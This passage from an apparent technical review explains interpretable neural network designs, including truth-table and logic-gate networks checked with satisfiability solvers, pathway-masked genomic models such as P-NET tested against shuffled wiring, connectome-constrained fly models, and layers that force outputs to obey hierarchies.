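### Keeping the tables small

Convolutional filters usually read several channels at once, so n grows quickly. A filter four steps long that reads 32 channels has 128 inputs, and its table would have about 3 × 10³⁸ rows. Benamira and colleagues divide the channels into groups and let each filter read only one group:

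n = patch size × number of channels / number of groups

For example, a filter five steps long with four channels has 20 inputs. With two groups, each filter has ten.

| Inputs (n) | Rows in the table | Conditions in an average formula before simplification |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 524,288 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10,485,760 |

The last column assumes that half the rows have an output of 1 and that each of those rows contributes n conditions. Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues limit n to 16. They report in *Truth Table Net* that a computer fills in a table of that size in less than a millisecond, but can guarantee the shortest formula only up to n = 12.

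Grouping prevents a filter from detecting patterns that involve channels from two groups. Even within a group, a single weighted sum is too simple for some patterns, such as "exactly one of these two inputs is 1". Each block therefore contains two layers of weights with a nonlinear activation between them, and only the block's inputs and final output have to be binary. In one test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, making the first of these layers eight times wider raised accuracy from 28% to 47% without adding a row to any table. The number of weights in a block is a poor guide to how complex its rule is. One published block has 20 weights but outputs 1 for only one of its 16 possible inputs.

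Larger tables make the network more accurate. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 77.5% at n = 4 to 84.3% at n = 12 and 89.1% at n = 24. But these networks begin with an ordinary convolutional layer, so the inputs to their tables are learned features without names.

### What the solver proves

A satisfiability solver, which searches for values that make a logical formula true, needs the formula as a list of clauses, each an OR of simple conditions, that must all be true together. If y is the output of the example filter, four clauses define it:

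- NOT x₀, or y
- NOT x₂, or x₃, or y
- NOT y, or x₀, or x₂
- NOT y, or x₀, or NOT x₃

Every filter adds clauses like these at each position, and its output can appear in the clauses of the next layer. More clauses represent the final layer, which adds up the features for each class.

To check whether small changes to a picture could alter its class, the program also requires that no pixel changes by more than a chosen amount ε and that the network's output is a different class. Any solution the solver finds is an altered picture that the network classifies differently. If the solver proves that there is no solution, no change within that limit can alter the class.

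Converting the pixels to bits makes the search easier because only some bits are uncertain. With a threshold of 0.5 and ε = 0.1, a pixel at 0.45 can cross the threshold but one at 0.2 can't. If x₀ is fixed at 1 in the example filter, the output is 1 whatever the uncertain bits are. If x₀ is fixed at 0 and x₂ at 1, the output is NOT x₃.

Researchers had already used solvers on binarised networks, whose weights and signals have only two possible values, for example in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Units in these networks usually have too many inputs for a truth table, so the program has to translate a long sum into clauses. Benamira and colleagues show that five published methods turn even the short inequality x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ ≤ 3 into four to 28 clauses, most of them with extra variables. A truth table shows that the inequality fails in only one of eight rows,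 so the single clause "NOT x₁, or x₂, or NOT x₃" is enough.

The next table compares truth-table networks with the binarised networks that Jia and Rinard tested in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020). Verified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which the solver proves that no allowed change alters the class. For both datasets, ε is a fraction of the full brightness range.

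| Dataset and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Verified accuracy | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Truth-table | 98.3% | 95.1% | 0.012 |
| | Binarised | 97.5% | 91.7% | 0.112 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Truth-table | 97.4% | 66.2% | 0.065 |
| | Binarised | 96.4% | 77.6% | 0.118 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Truth-table | 49.2% | 32.3% | 0.060 |
| | Binarised | 47.4% | 30.5% | 0.175 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Truth-table | 31.1% | 21.1% | 0.040 |
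| | Binarised | 35.0% | 22.6% | 0.178 |

The truth-table networks had higher verified accuracy for small changes and lower for large ones. They were faster in every comparison in the table, although the 2022 paper's discussion makes an exception for the smaller change on CIFAR-10. The networks were small, with about 87,000 parameters in three of the tests and 18,000 in the last, and each result comes from a single run. For the larger change on MNIST, the solver took 0.0008 seconds, so most of the 0.065 seconds probably went into building the formula.

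The gap in speed is much larger for ordinary networks. On benchmarks from a verification competition, α-β-CROWN, a leading program, averaged 96 seconds per problem on MNIST and ran out of time on 13% of problems. On CIFAR-10, it averaged 175 seconds and ran out of time on 27%. Verifying truth-table networks at the same noise levels took 0.06 and 0.14 seconds and never ran out of time. But these are different networks, and Benamira and colleagues acknowledge that the competition compares programs, not architectures. The difference could still matter to a user who is free to choose the architecture. In one of the CIFAR-10 benchmarks, the ordinary network had a verified accuracy of 27%, compared with 31% for the truth-table network.

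The proof is also more exact, because a truth table contains no real numbers for a computer to round. Such rounding can make proofs about ordinary networks fail. However, truth-table networks have poor ordinary accuracy. The best one in the table got 49% on CIFAR-10, while *Truth Table Net* lists a much larger binarised network with 91%.

Exact formulas don't guarantee a quick answer. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) shows that a basic robustness question is coNP-complete, so no known method answers every case quickly. Small tables make fast proofs more likely, but the solver may still fail to finish in a reasonable time.

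### Networks made of learned gates

Another design reduces every filter or unit to one of the 16 logic gates with two inputs, such as AND, OR and XOR ("exactly one of the two"). In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022) train such networks by making each unit a mixture of all 16 gates. They replace each gate with a smooth version (AND becomes x × y, for example), and training adjusts each gate's share of the mixture. After training, each unit keeps only the gate with the largest share. The finished networks can process more than a million MNIST digits per second on one processor core.

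Rounding each unit to a single gate can reduce accuracy. Suppose a unit is 60% AND and 40% OR, and its inputs are 1 and 0. During training, its output is 0.4. After rounding, the unit is an AND gate and its output is 0, although later units learned to work with 0.4. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic drop in accuracy when all the units are rounded at once. Its method reduces the drop by rounding the convolutional layers one at a time during training, so that later layers can adapt. Truth-table filters avoid this problem because their inputs and outputs are already binary during training.

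Accuracy also depends on how the units are connected. Petersen and colleagues choose each unit's two inputs at random and never change them. Wang and colleagues give each unit 16 candidates, each a gate with its own pair of inputs. When one candidate's share reaches 95%, they replace the other 15 and keep searching. If no candidate has more than 40% once the shares have settled, they replace all 16. With the same number of units, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

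*Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024) uses a small tree of gates as each filter. A tree that reads eight values needs seven gates. Wang and colleagues use one gate per filter instead, since training can search the whole patch for the best pair of inputs. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its counts are only roughly comparable, because Wang and colleagues count operations after removing redundant gates.

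| Network | Accuracy | Gates or binary operations |
|---|---|---|
| Truth tables, n = 6 | 50.1% | 565,000 |
| Truth tables, n = 12 | 70.8% | 189 million |
| Truth tables, n = 12, after an ordinary first layer | 84.6% | 1.2 billion |
| Learned gates, largest version | 62.1% | 5.1 million |
| Trees of learned gates, medium version | 71.4% | 3.7 million |
| Compact Boolean network, large version | 72.1% | 1.1 million |

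At about 70% accuracy, the compact Boolean network needs far fewer gates than the truth-table network. On MNIST, another network by Wang and colleagues reached 99.38% accuracy and took 6.48 nanoseconds per digit on a programmable chip. Truth-table networks are easier to train. They reached 70% on CIFAR-10 in under an hour, while the largest of the earlier gate networks took 90 hours to reach 62%.

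Gate networks are also well suited to checking with solvers. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) give a solver two copies of a network. The solver searches all possible pairs of people, not just those in a test set, for two who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, but get different predictions. The test counts only predictions above a confidence threshold, where confidence is the winning class's share of all the output gates that are on. If 18 of 24 active gates belong to the winning class, the confidence is 0.75. The researchers then search for the lowest threshold at which no such pair exists.

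The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates each. On four of the five datasets, which cover income, law school and criminal justice, the search always finished within the eight-hour limit. On the fifth, German credit records, it failed for networks with more than 100 gates per layer, the smallest of which had only 450 gates in total. Even a successful proof doesn't rule out indirect discrimination, because the network can still use other facts correlated with ethnicity.

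As with a large monotone network, it can be possible to prove properties of a gate network without being able to read it. A gate might compute "this pixel is brighter than a third of the maximum, XOR that pixel is brighter than two thirds". The statement is exact, but few people could say how it helps to recognise a cat. Each gate in the next layer combines two such results, so a gate ten layers deep can depend on 1,024 inputs. The intermediate values have no names, and nobody could check a million gates one by one. In a truth-table network with large tables, even a single formula can be too long to read.

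### Learned rules and expert rules

KBANN starts with an expert's rules, whereas truth-table networks learn rules from data and present them in a form an expert can read. Limiting n shortens the rules but adds no knowledge about the task. People add that knowledge when they choose and name the inputs, mark impossible combinations or edit the finished rules.

Benamira, Guérand and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables*, apply this to US census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Each rule can add or subtract a point, and the network predicts a high income if the total is positive. One rule adds a point for more than 11 years of education, investment gains above $4,200 or investment losses above $228. The network has eight conditions in all and is 83.6% accurate.

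Readers can spot problems in rules this short that an accuracy score would not show. One rule depends on whether a person was born in particular Latin American countries, and Benamira and colleagues warn that the network would probably do badly in South America. Another network trained on the same data had 29 conditions, including whether a person was Black and whether a person was Asian. Removing those two conditions raised its accuracy from 82.28% to 82.43%.

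Benamira and colleagues also edited the first network by hand. Changing a threshold and adding two conditions raised accuracy to 84.0%, and adding a rule about age and occupation raised it to 84.6%. Only part of this is expert knowledge, because they chose the new education threshold by optimising it on the training data and added only countries that improved the result. The new rule also uses "statistical weight", a number the census uses for sampling. They included it because most of their other networks used it, although they note that it gives no clear information about an individual. The 2023 paper presents these edits only to illustrate what is possible by hand.

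Higher accuracy also requires many more rules. The order of columns in a census table is arbitrary, so a filter may never cover two related columns at once. Adding shuffled copies of the columns helps, but it increases the number of rules. In one comparison, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 84.2% while the network grew from 6 rules with 24 conditions to 130 rules with 673 conditions.

Other rule models can be much simpler. On the census data, the most accurate version in the 2023 paper reached 85.1% accuracy with 288 rules and about 22,900 conditions. A generalised linear rule model, which adds up weighted rules without a neural network, reached 85.2% with 16 rules and 23 conditions. Benamira and colleagues acknowledge that this model offers a better balance, but report that it could not handle their genetic datasets, which have more than 20,000 features. On one of these, their method produced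 9,472 rules and reached 83.48% accuracy, compared with 83.33% for a linear model.

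## Wiring copied from biological hierarchies and maps, and tested against random wiring

Genetic datasets of this size are hard to learn from because many disease studies have only a few hundred patients. Connecting 20,000 inputs to even 100 units takes two million weights, far more than data from so few patients can determine. Biologists have spent decades recording which genes work together, and designers can use these records to decide which connections a network may have.

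### From a table of genes to a mask

A pathway is a set of molecular interactions that together carry out a task in the cell, such as repairing DNA. Public databases such as Reactome and KEGG list the genes in each pathway. Such a list becomes a mask M when it has one row per pathway, one column per gene, a 1 wherever the gene belongs to the pathway and a 0 everywhere else. The layer then computes

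y = (W * M)x + b

where x holds the gene values, W the learned weights and b the biases, and * multiplies two tables entry by entry. A made-up example has four genes and two pathways.

| | Gene A | Gene B | Gene C | Gene D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway 1, mask | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pathway 1, weights | 0.5 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Pathway 2, mask | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pathway 2, weights | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.6 |

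Suppose a tumour has altered copies of A, C and D (value 1) but not of B (value 0), and the biases are zero. Pathway 1 gets 0.5 and pathway 2 gets 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Without the mask they would get 1.6 and 0.6. The mask also multiplies the gradient, so training can never bring a blocked link into use, whereas KBANN's added links started at zero but could grow.

Designers can stack such layers because biological catalogues are arranged with narrow terms under broader ones. *Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks* (2025) explains that the weight between two terms is learnable only if one is a child of the other in the catalogue, and otherwise stays at zero. The review lists eleven methods that use some version of this design, often called a visible neural network.

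### A yeast cell and a prostate tumour

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function of a cell*, built DCell, a model of yeast. Its wiring comes from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue that arranges the parts and processes of cells from specific to general. The inputs are genes, the output is a trait of the whole cell, such as growth, and between them are 2,526 cellular subsystems. Each subsystem is a group of 20 to 1,075 units because cellular components often do several jobs, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *Modeling Structure in a Cell*. Every unit in a child group connects to every unit in its parent group, so the labels apply to whole groups rather than to individual units.

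Ideker reports in *Developing the D-Cell* that DCell, trained on several million genotypes, simulates growth nearly as accurately as laboratory observations. According to the review *Incorporating biological structure into machine learning models in biomedicine*, it performs about as well as an unconstrained network. To interpret a prediction, a biologist deletes a gene in the model and looks for subsystems with high outputs, which suggest that the deletion affects them strongly. The review also reports that the developers of DeepGO, which predicts what a protein does and also followed the Gene Ontology, later got better results from a convolutional network that ignored the hierarchy.

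*How a yeast cell helps crack open the 'black box'* (2018) reported that Ideker's group was generating data for a DCell of human cancer. The best-known cancer model of this type, P-NET, came from a different group. Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*. P-NET predicts whether a prostate tumour is primary or has spread and become resistant to hormone treatment. Each gene has one unit with three inputs, for mutations, extra copies and missing copies. Masks from Reactome then link genes to pathways, and pathways to broader ones, through five layers with 3,007 pathways in all. This leaves about 71,000 weights, compared with more than 270 million in a fully connected network with the same units.

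P-NET also makes a prediction after every hidden layer and averages these predictions. This makes each layer useful by itself, but part of every final prediction comes from the gene layer without passing through the pathways.

The data covered 1,013 tumours, 680 of them primary. P-NET's AUROC was 0.93 and its accuracy was 83%, compared with 67% for always predicting "primary". It outperformed logistic regression, support vector machines and decision trees. It correctly classified 73% of primary tumours and 80% of metastatic tumours from two other studies. Some of its errors may be informative, because among patients with primary tumours, those whom P-NET wrongly placed in the resistant group were more likely to have a later biochemical recurrence, an early sign in the blood that the cancer has returned.

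Elmarakeby and colleagues ranked the units with DeepLIFT, which is applied after training. It compares the output for a patient with the output for a reference input and divides the difference among the units of a layer. The researchers then summed each unit's shares over the test patients and took the absolute value of the sum. A unit that raises the score by 0.3 for one patient and lowers it by 0.3 for another therefore gets a total of zero, even though it affected both scores.

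Well-known genes appear in many pathways, so they have more routes to the output and tend to get higher scores. Elmarakeby and colleagues correct for this by dividing a unit's score by its number of links, but only if that number is more than five standard deviations above the average. Scores can therefore change abruptly at the limit. If the limit were 70 links, a unit with 70 links and a score of 7 would keep its score, while a unit with 71 links and the same score would drop to about 0.1.

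The top genes included *AR*, *TP53*, *PTEN* and *RB1*, all known to drive prostate cancer. A less expected one was *MDM4*, whose protein blocks the tumour suppressor p53. An earlier screen of 17,255 gene sequences had linked extra *MDM4* activity to resistance to the drug enzalutamide. When the researchers disabled *MDM4* in four prostate cancer cell lines, 50–80% fewer cells were viable after 12 days than in the controls. A drug that inhibits the MDM4 protein also worked better on cells with a normal *TP53* gene, as expected from the protein's known role in blocking p53.

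This is evidence that *MDM4* matters in these cells, but it is weaker evidence that P-NET can identify important genes, because the experiments didn't include genes it had ranked low. Resistant tumours also had extra copies of *MDM4* significantly more often than primary ones, but a simple count is enough to find that difference, without any pathway information.

### Rankings that change between training runs

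P-NET's published ranking came from a single training run. *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* (2023) retrained the network 50 times with different random starting weights and compared the importance scores. The units that score as important can differ between retrained networks, even when the networks are equally accurate. The random seed has no biological meaning, so there is no reason to prefer one run's ranking over another's, and the uncertainty in a ranking can't be estimated from one run.

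This can happen when two pathways have identical genes. If their units always have the same value, the output depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights. Training may end with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 or with 0.1 and 0.9, and a biologist would draw opposite conclusions about which pathway matters more.

One remedy is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network can't rely on any one of them. In *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* (2020), dropout made the weights of redundant units almost identical from run to run, with a correlation of 0.99. This makes the ranking repeatable, but it can't show which of two interchangeable pathways is active in the cell, because the data don't contain that information.

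Small samples make the problem worse. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (2025), a critical review, warns that interpretations can also vary greatly with the split between training and test data.

P-NET's developers later tested it on simulated data, where they knew which genes mattered (Miller, Roman and colleagues, 2025, *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*). They gave some genes a different average in the two groups of patients and others a different pattern of correlation. With 1,000 simulated patients, stronger correlation patterns improved the predictions in only one setting, but with 10,000 they generally helped. When the averages were also informative, P-NET made less use of the correlations, even where it had enough data to detect them. The real prostate dataset has about 1,000 patients, so P-NET probably relies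 mostly on the effects of single genes there, even though its pathway layers are mainly meant to combine genes.

In a simpler simulation with one altered gene, P-NET ranked that gene first whenever it predicted better than chance, but its rankings were uninformative when its predictions were near chance.

Miller and colleagues also added inherited gene variants to the tumour data. The predictions did not improve, but *BRCA2*, which earlier studies had linked to metastasis, rose from 388th to 78th in the ranking of 4,854 genes. They also report that *BRCA2* ranked first in a test on inherited variants alone. P-NET predicted poorly on those data, so by the study's own warning this result deserves little weight.

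### The same networks with shuffled pathways

Elmarakeby and colleagues compared P-NET with two dense networks. The first had the same number of weights as P-NET and did worse at every sample size, significantly so with up to 500 patients. But P-NET has 27,687 inputs, so a dense network limited to 71,000 weights can have only two or three units in its first hidden layer. The second had as many units as P-NET but 14 million weights, and it also did worse. Neither comparison shows whether P-NET did better because of the biology or because it has many units with few links each. Testing that requires a control with the same units and number of links but the wrong genes in each pathway.

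Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, ran this test on published models. Their survey table lists 20 models, but two lacked usable code and three lacked usable data, so they compared 15. For each one, they shuffled the links between genes and pathways, or between pathways, without changing the number of links per pathway. They then trained and tested the original and shuffled versions on 20 random splits of the data.

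The randomised versions of three models (MPVNN, DeepKEGG and PathDNN) performed significantly better, and the other twelve models showed no significant difference. The table gives some of the results. The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model correctly predicts who survives longer, and R² is the share of variation that a model explains. The ranges cover different ways of shuffling.

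| Model | Prediction | Measure | Real pathways | Shuffled pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | Prostate cancer stage | AUROC | 0.899 | 0.887–0.896 |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | AUROC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| BINN | Disease type from proteins | Accuracy | 0.944 | 0.937–0.958 |
| MPVNN | Cancer survival | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 |
| DeepKEGG | Cancer recurrence | AUROC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| PathDNN | Drug sensitivity | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |

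The three significant differences are small, and two of them are averages over several cancers. DeepKEGG's difference comes mostly from bladder cancer. With MPVNN, shuffling helped in six cancers, hurt in three and made no difference in one. In liver cancer, for example, shuffling the pathways lowered the score from 0.710 to 0.598. Across the 15 models, real biological wiring gave no measurable advantage in accuracy, though these results don't show that incorrect wiring is better.

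To check the result, Caranzano and colleagues repeated the shuffling 30 times in five models and found that the original shuffle was typical. They also removed the most predictive genes, which might have hidden the benefit of pathways, but still found no difference. Finally, they varied the share of blocked links from 60% to 99%. In BINN and DeepKEGG, a different share worked significantly better than the one the pathways imposed, so they recommend choosing the share by validation instead of taking it from a database.

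Shuffling kept the size of each pathway but not the number of pathways each gene belongs to. In real databases, a few well-known genes appear in dozens of pathways while others appear in one or none, and shuffling spreads the links more evenly. The random networks may therefore have benefited from better coverage of the genes even as they lost the correct groupings. Caranzano and colleagues suggest that missing genes may be limiting the performance of the real pathways. A shuffle that also kept each gene's number of links would separate the two effects.

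The critical review of visible networks describes a test that seems to favor biological wiring, in which removing the biological mask from a model called PBAC made its predictions of drug response worse. But removing the mask also turns a sparse layer into a dense one, so this test, like the comparisons with dense networks, can't separate the effect of the biological wiring from the effect of sparsity.

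Shuffled networks also found disease genes. Of the 100 most important features in DeepKEGG, 21 were related to tumours when the model used real pathways and 20 when it used shuffled ones. The real and shuffled versions of PINNet both gave significantly higher importance to known Alzheimer's genes. In two other models, the importance rankings of the real and shuffled versions had correlations of 0.40 and 0.56. These correlations are hard to judge without knowing how well the rankings from two runs of the same unshuffled model agree.

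All these tests concern genes, which keep their identities when the pathways change. Any network that predicts well has to use informative genes, whatever the wiring. The tests provide less evidence about the pathway units, which the designers wanted to interpret. A biologist can learn nothing about the cell cycle from a unit labelled "cell cycle" that receives 50 arbitrary genes, however accurate the network is. Caranzano and colleagues accept this for PathCNN, which ranks whole pathways. They did not compare its explanations because a shuffled pathway no longer represents a real one.

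As with TRACE's medical groups, designers can defend the correct wiring on the grounds that it makes a network easier to audit without reducing accuracy. This defence assumes that a unit wired to the right genes comes to represent the pathway in its label, an assumption that equal accuracy under random wiring does not support.

### Rules mined from the data

*BIRDNet* (Dash, 2026) gives each unit a much narrower and more exact meaning. A program finds pairwise rules in the training data, such as "if gene A is high, gene B is high", and these rules determine the network's wiring. The rules don't come from experts, but BIRDNet is included here because Dash ran the matched controls that earlier designs lacked.

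The program first divides each gene's values into low and high. It sorts them, tries every position for a single step and chooses the one with the smallest squared error. For each ordered pair of genes, it then considers four rules:

- if A is high, B is high
- if A is low, B is low
- if A is high, B is low
- if A is low, B is high

The program counts the samples that break each rule and compares that count with the number expected if the genes were independent. Suppose A is high in 300 of 1,000 samples and B is high in 400. If the genes were independent, A would be high and B low in about 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 180 samples. If this happens in only 20, the first rule is too reliable to be chance. The program accepts a rule if independent genes would produce a count that low less than one time in a million, and if exceptions make up no more than 5% of the data.

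Because the 5% limit is a share of all samples, a rule about a rarely active gene can pass the tests even if it is often wrong. If A and B are each high in 100 of 1,000 samples, independence predicts 90 exceptions to the first rule. With 45 exceptions, the rule passes both tests, even though it fails in 45 of the 100 samples where A is high.

Each accepted rule becomes one unit, and a mask connects the unit only to its two genes. With d inputs, at most 2/d of the layer's weights can be active, however many rules there are, which is 0.1% for 2,000 genes. The program then mines rules among the outputs of these units and builds a second layer in the same way. It builds at most two of these layers, each with up to 5,000 units. An ordinary dense layer makes the final prediction.

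The type of rule sets the starting signs of the two weights. Both are positive for "if A is high, B is high", so the unit is active when both genes are high. The rule is also true when both are low, or when only B is high, but the unit is then usually inactive. The reversed rule, "if B is high, A is high", has the same starting signs. The unit therefore detects that two genes are high together, and only its label shows the direction of the rule. The mask fixes which two genes are connected to each unit, but Dash describes no mechanism to stop training from changing the signs.

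Dash tested BIRDNet on six datasets of gene activity or protein levels, with 566 to 10,051 samples. The table shows the AUROC. "Best baseline" is the highest score among a dense network with the same layers, logistic regression with a penalty that removes weak features, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. "Shuffled" keeps the pattern of links but swaps the gene identities, and "random" chooses the pairs at random.

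| Dataset | BIRDNet | Best baseline | Shuffled | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse proteins | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| TCGA proteins (27 cancers) | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| GSE39582 (colon cancer) | 0.958 | 0.976 | 0.978 | 0.982 |
| UCI gene expression | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| METABRIC (breast cancer) | 0.947 | 0.966 | 0.962 | 0.970 |
| TCGA gene activity (26 classes) | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

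BIRDNet stays within 0.02 of the best baseline on every dataset. Every method scores above 0.99 on four of the six datasets, so the comparison depends on the other two. The gaps in accuracy are larger, at 6.5 percentage points on colon cancer, 5.5 on the TCGA gene data and 4.6 on METABRIC. On the four datasets with 2,000 genes, BIRDNet has about 95 times fewer active parameters than the dense network. Only 30,000 of BIRDNet's roughly 370,000 active parameters are in the rule layers, and the rest are in the dense layer that combines the rules.

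Shuffled pairs did at least as well as mined ones on five of the six datasets, and on the sixth the two scores were equal to three decimal places. Shuffled pairs also beat every baseline on both of the harder datasets. A sparse network of two-input units therefore works well on these data, and choosing the pairs by mining makes it slightly worse. One likely reason is that mined pairs are redundant. If A and B nearly always rise together, a unit with both as inputs gets little more information than a unit with one, while a random pair usually provides two separate pieces of information.

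The size of the loss also depends on how the 2,000 genes are chosen. Dash had selected the genes that best separated the classes. When he instead selected the most variable genes on METABRIC, BIRDNet's AUROC rose to 0.959 and the shuffled network's lead over it shrank from 0.015 to 0.002.

Dash responds to these controls by arguing that the mined wiring contributes meaning instead of accuracy. Unlike a shuffled unit, a mined unit represents a relationship that holds in the data. Some of the rules match known biology. For HER2-positive breast cancer, the top rule is "if *STARD3* is high, *GRB7* is high", and both genes lie in a stretch of DNA that these tumours often copy many times. Of the tumours that activate this rule's unit, 55% are HER2-positive, nearly five times the usual rate. The top rule for cervical cancer is less reliable, because only 17% of the samples that activate it are cervical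 cancers.

The reply is partly fair, since a loss of under 0.02 in AUROC may be acceptable in exchange for units that a biologist recognises. But the program finds the rules before any training, so a biologist could get the whole list without the network. The network adds a measure of which rules matter for a prediction, and that measure depends heavily on the dense final layer. A shuffled unit is also just as easy to describe, as "these two genes are high together", and lacks only the assurance that the genes are related.

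Logistic regression, which gives one weight per gene, matched or beat BIRDNet's AUROC on five of the six datasets. Dash does not claim that BIRDNet predicts better, and leaves open which model's explanations scientists would find more useful. A test with readers, like Pinto's test of the student-behaviour filters, could answer that.

### Networks wired like a fly's brain

No instrument measures the activity of a pathway such as "cell cycle checkpoints" as a single number, so researchers can't directly check whether a pathway unit has the right value. In a network wired like a nervous system, each unit stands for a neuron, so researchers can compare the units with recordings from neurons. The wiring comes from a connectome, a map of a brain's neurons and their connections. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), by Lappalainen, Tschopp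 and colleagues, compares the units of such a network with neural activity in the fly.

A match with recordings would support the labels on the units. Two papers from 2026 reached opposite conclusions on the separate question of whether real wiring helps a network learn.

*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) compared the fly's connectome with random wiring in flyvis, a model of the fly's visual system with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The task was to report which way an edge was moving. When both networks started from weights already trained on the connectome, the connectome network had a lower loss after five training steps (0.514 against 0.698), and its units were far less active. The random network's loss was lower by 0.002 when Dhiman gave both the same untrained starting weights, and nearly all the difference in activity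 disappeared.

He then used a stricter control that preserves each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections. It swaps the ends of two connections, turning a→b and c→d into a→d and c→b. Against this control, the loss differed by 0.0003 and the connectome's units were slightly more active. Five separately rewired networks gave similar results.

This experiment can't establish that wiring is unimportant. Dhiman made 250,000 swaps, which change at most 500,000 connections, so the control kept at least two thirds of the fly's wiring. The networks also had only five or ten training steps. Always answering (0, 0) for the direction's two coordinates would give a loss of 0.5 if the errors are averaged, as is usual in software, or 1.0 if they are added, as in the paper's formula. Both networks had losses of about 0.52 after five steps, so if the errors were averaged, neither had learned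 anything yet.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, trained their networks fully. They used the connectome of a whole fly brain to control a simulated body with 59 outputs for its joints and feet. Each connection's strength is fixed at its number of excitatory synapses minus its number of inhibitory ones. Training adjusts a small set of numbers for each neuron and the shared rule by which neurons update. The network first imitated an existing controller and then improved by trial and error. The table gives the network's average error in body angle, in degrees, at different walking speeds and turning rates.

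| Wiring | Connection strengths | 2 cm/s, straight | 3 cm/s, straight | 3 cm/s, turning at 4 rad/s | 3 cm/s, turning at 7 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectome | Synapse counts | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| Connectome | All 1 | 4.91 | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
| Rewired, same number of links per neuron | All 1 | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Random | All 1 | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
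| Ordinary dense network | Learned | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

In the main comparison for the fastest turn, the connectome's error is 8.29 and the rewired network's is 13.55. The two networks differ in both wiring and connection strengths, because only the connectome has real synapse counts. With every strength set to 1 in both, the errors are 11.00 and 13.55, so about half the gap came from the strengths. In the other three conditions, the wiring accounts for most or all of the advantage. This is the best evidence in this section that copied wiring can improve performance.

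The papers don't contradict each other, since they differ in task, length of training and how thoroughly they scrambled the wiring. Their controls also measure different things. Comparison with purely random wiring measures the effect of the connectome's whole structure, including the fact that some neurons have many more links than others. For the fastest turn, the connectome's advantage by that comparison would be 114 degrees even with equal strengths. Against rewiring that preserves the number of links, the advantage is 2.55 degrees, which is the part that depends on which neurons connect to which. But rewiring also destroys the symmetry between the two halves of the brain and the clustering of related neurons, so an artificial network with those two properties might do as well as the connectome.

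The same issue affects Jin and colleagues' interpretation of the units. In the trained connectome network, sensory, central and motor neurons developed distinct patterns of activity, which the researchers describe as consistent with recordings from real flies. They found no such separation in a purely random network and conclude that the fly's wiring produces it. But the random network also walked worst, and they did not report the same analysis for the rewired network, which controlled the body far better and would have been a more demanding test.

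## Layers that force the output to obey a rule

Connecting units to the right genes or neurons does not restrict the network's final output. A network that labels photographs may score "cat" at 0.8 and "animal" at 0.6. With a cutoff of 0.7, it will apply the label "cat" but not "animal", which breaks the rule that every cat is an animal. Designers can prevent this by adding a final layer, with no learned parameters, that converts any scores into scores that obey the rule. The layer's formula guarantees this, so there is no need to run a solver on the trained network.

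### Class hierarchies

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks*, built such a layer for labels that form a hierarchy. Their design, C-HMCNN, starts with an ordinary network that gives each class a score. The last layer then computes

output for a class = the highest score among the class and all its subclasses

Cat has no subclasses in this example, so it stays at 0.8, while animal rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Cat and all its subclasses are also subclasses of animal, so animal's maximum is taken over every score used for cat. Including more scores can't lower a maximum, so animal never scores below cat, and no cutoff can select cat without animal.

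Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz tested C-HMCNN on 20 datasets, most of them about gene function, with up to 4,166 classes. It had the best score on 17, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. Its lead over the next best system was often tiny (0.255 against 0.252 on one gene dataset) but large on images of microalgae (0.758 against 0.530). The rival systems' final answers also had to obey the hierarchy, so these tests don't show how many violations the layer removed.

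### Regions with known corners

For numerical outputs, the rule may be that the answer lies in a certain region, such as the part of a photograph that contains a face. Brosowsky, Keck and colleagues, in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*, handle convex regions, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. Their network, ConstraintNet, produces one number for each corner of the region. A softmax turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the corners:

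output = w₁ × corner 1 + w₂ × corner 2 + …

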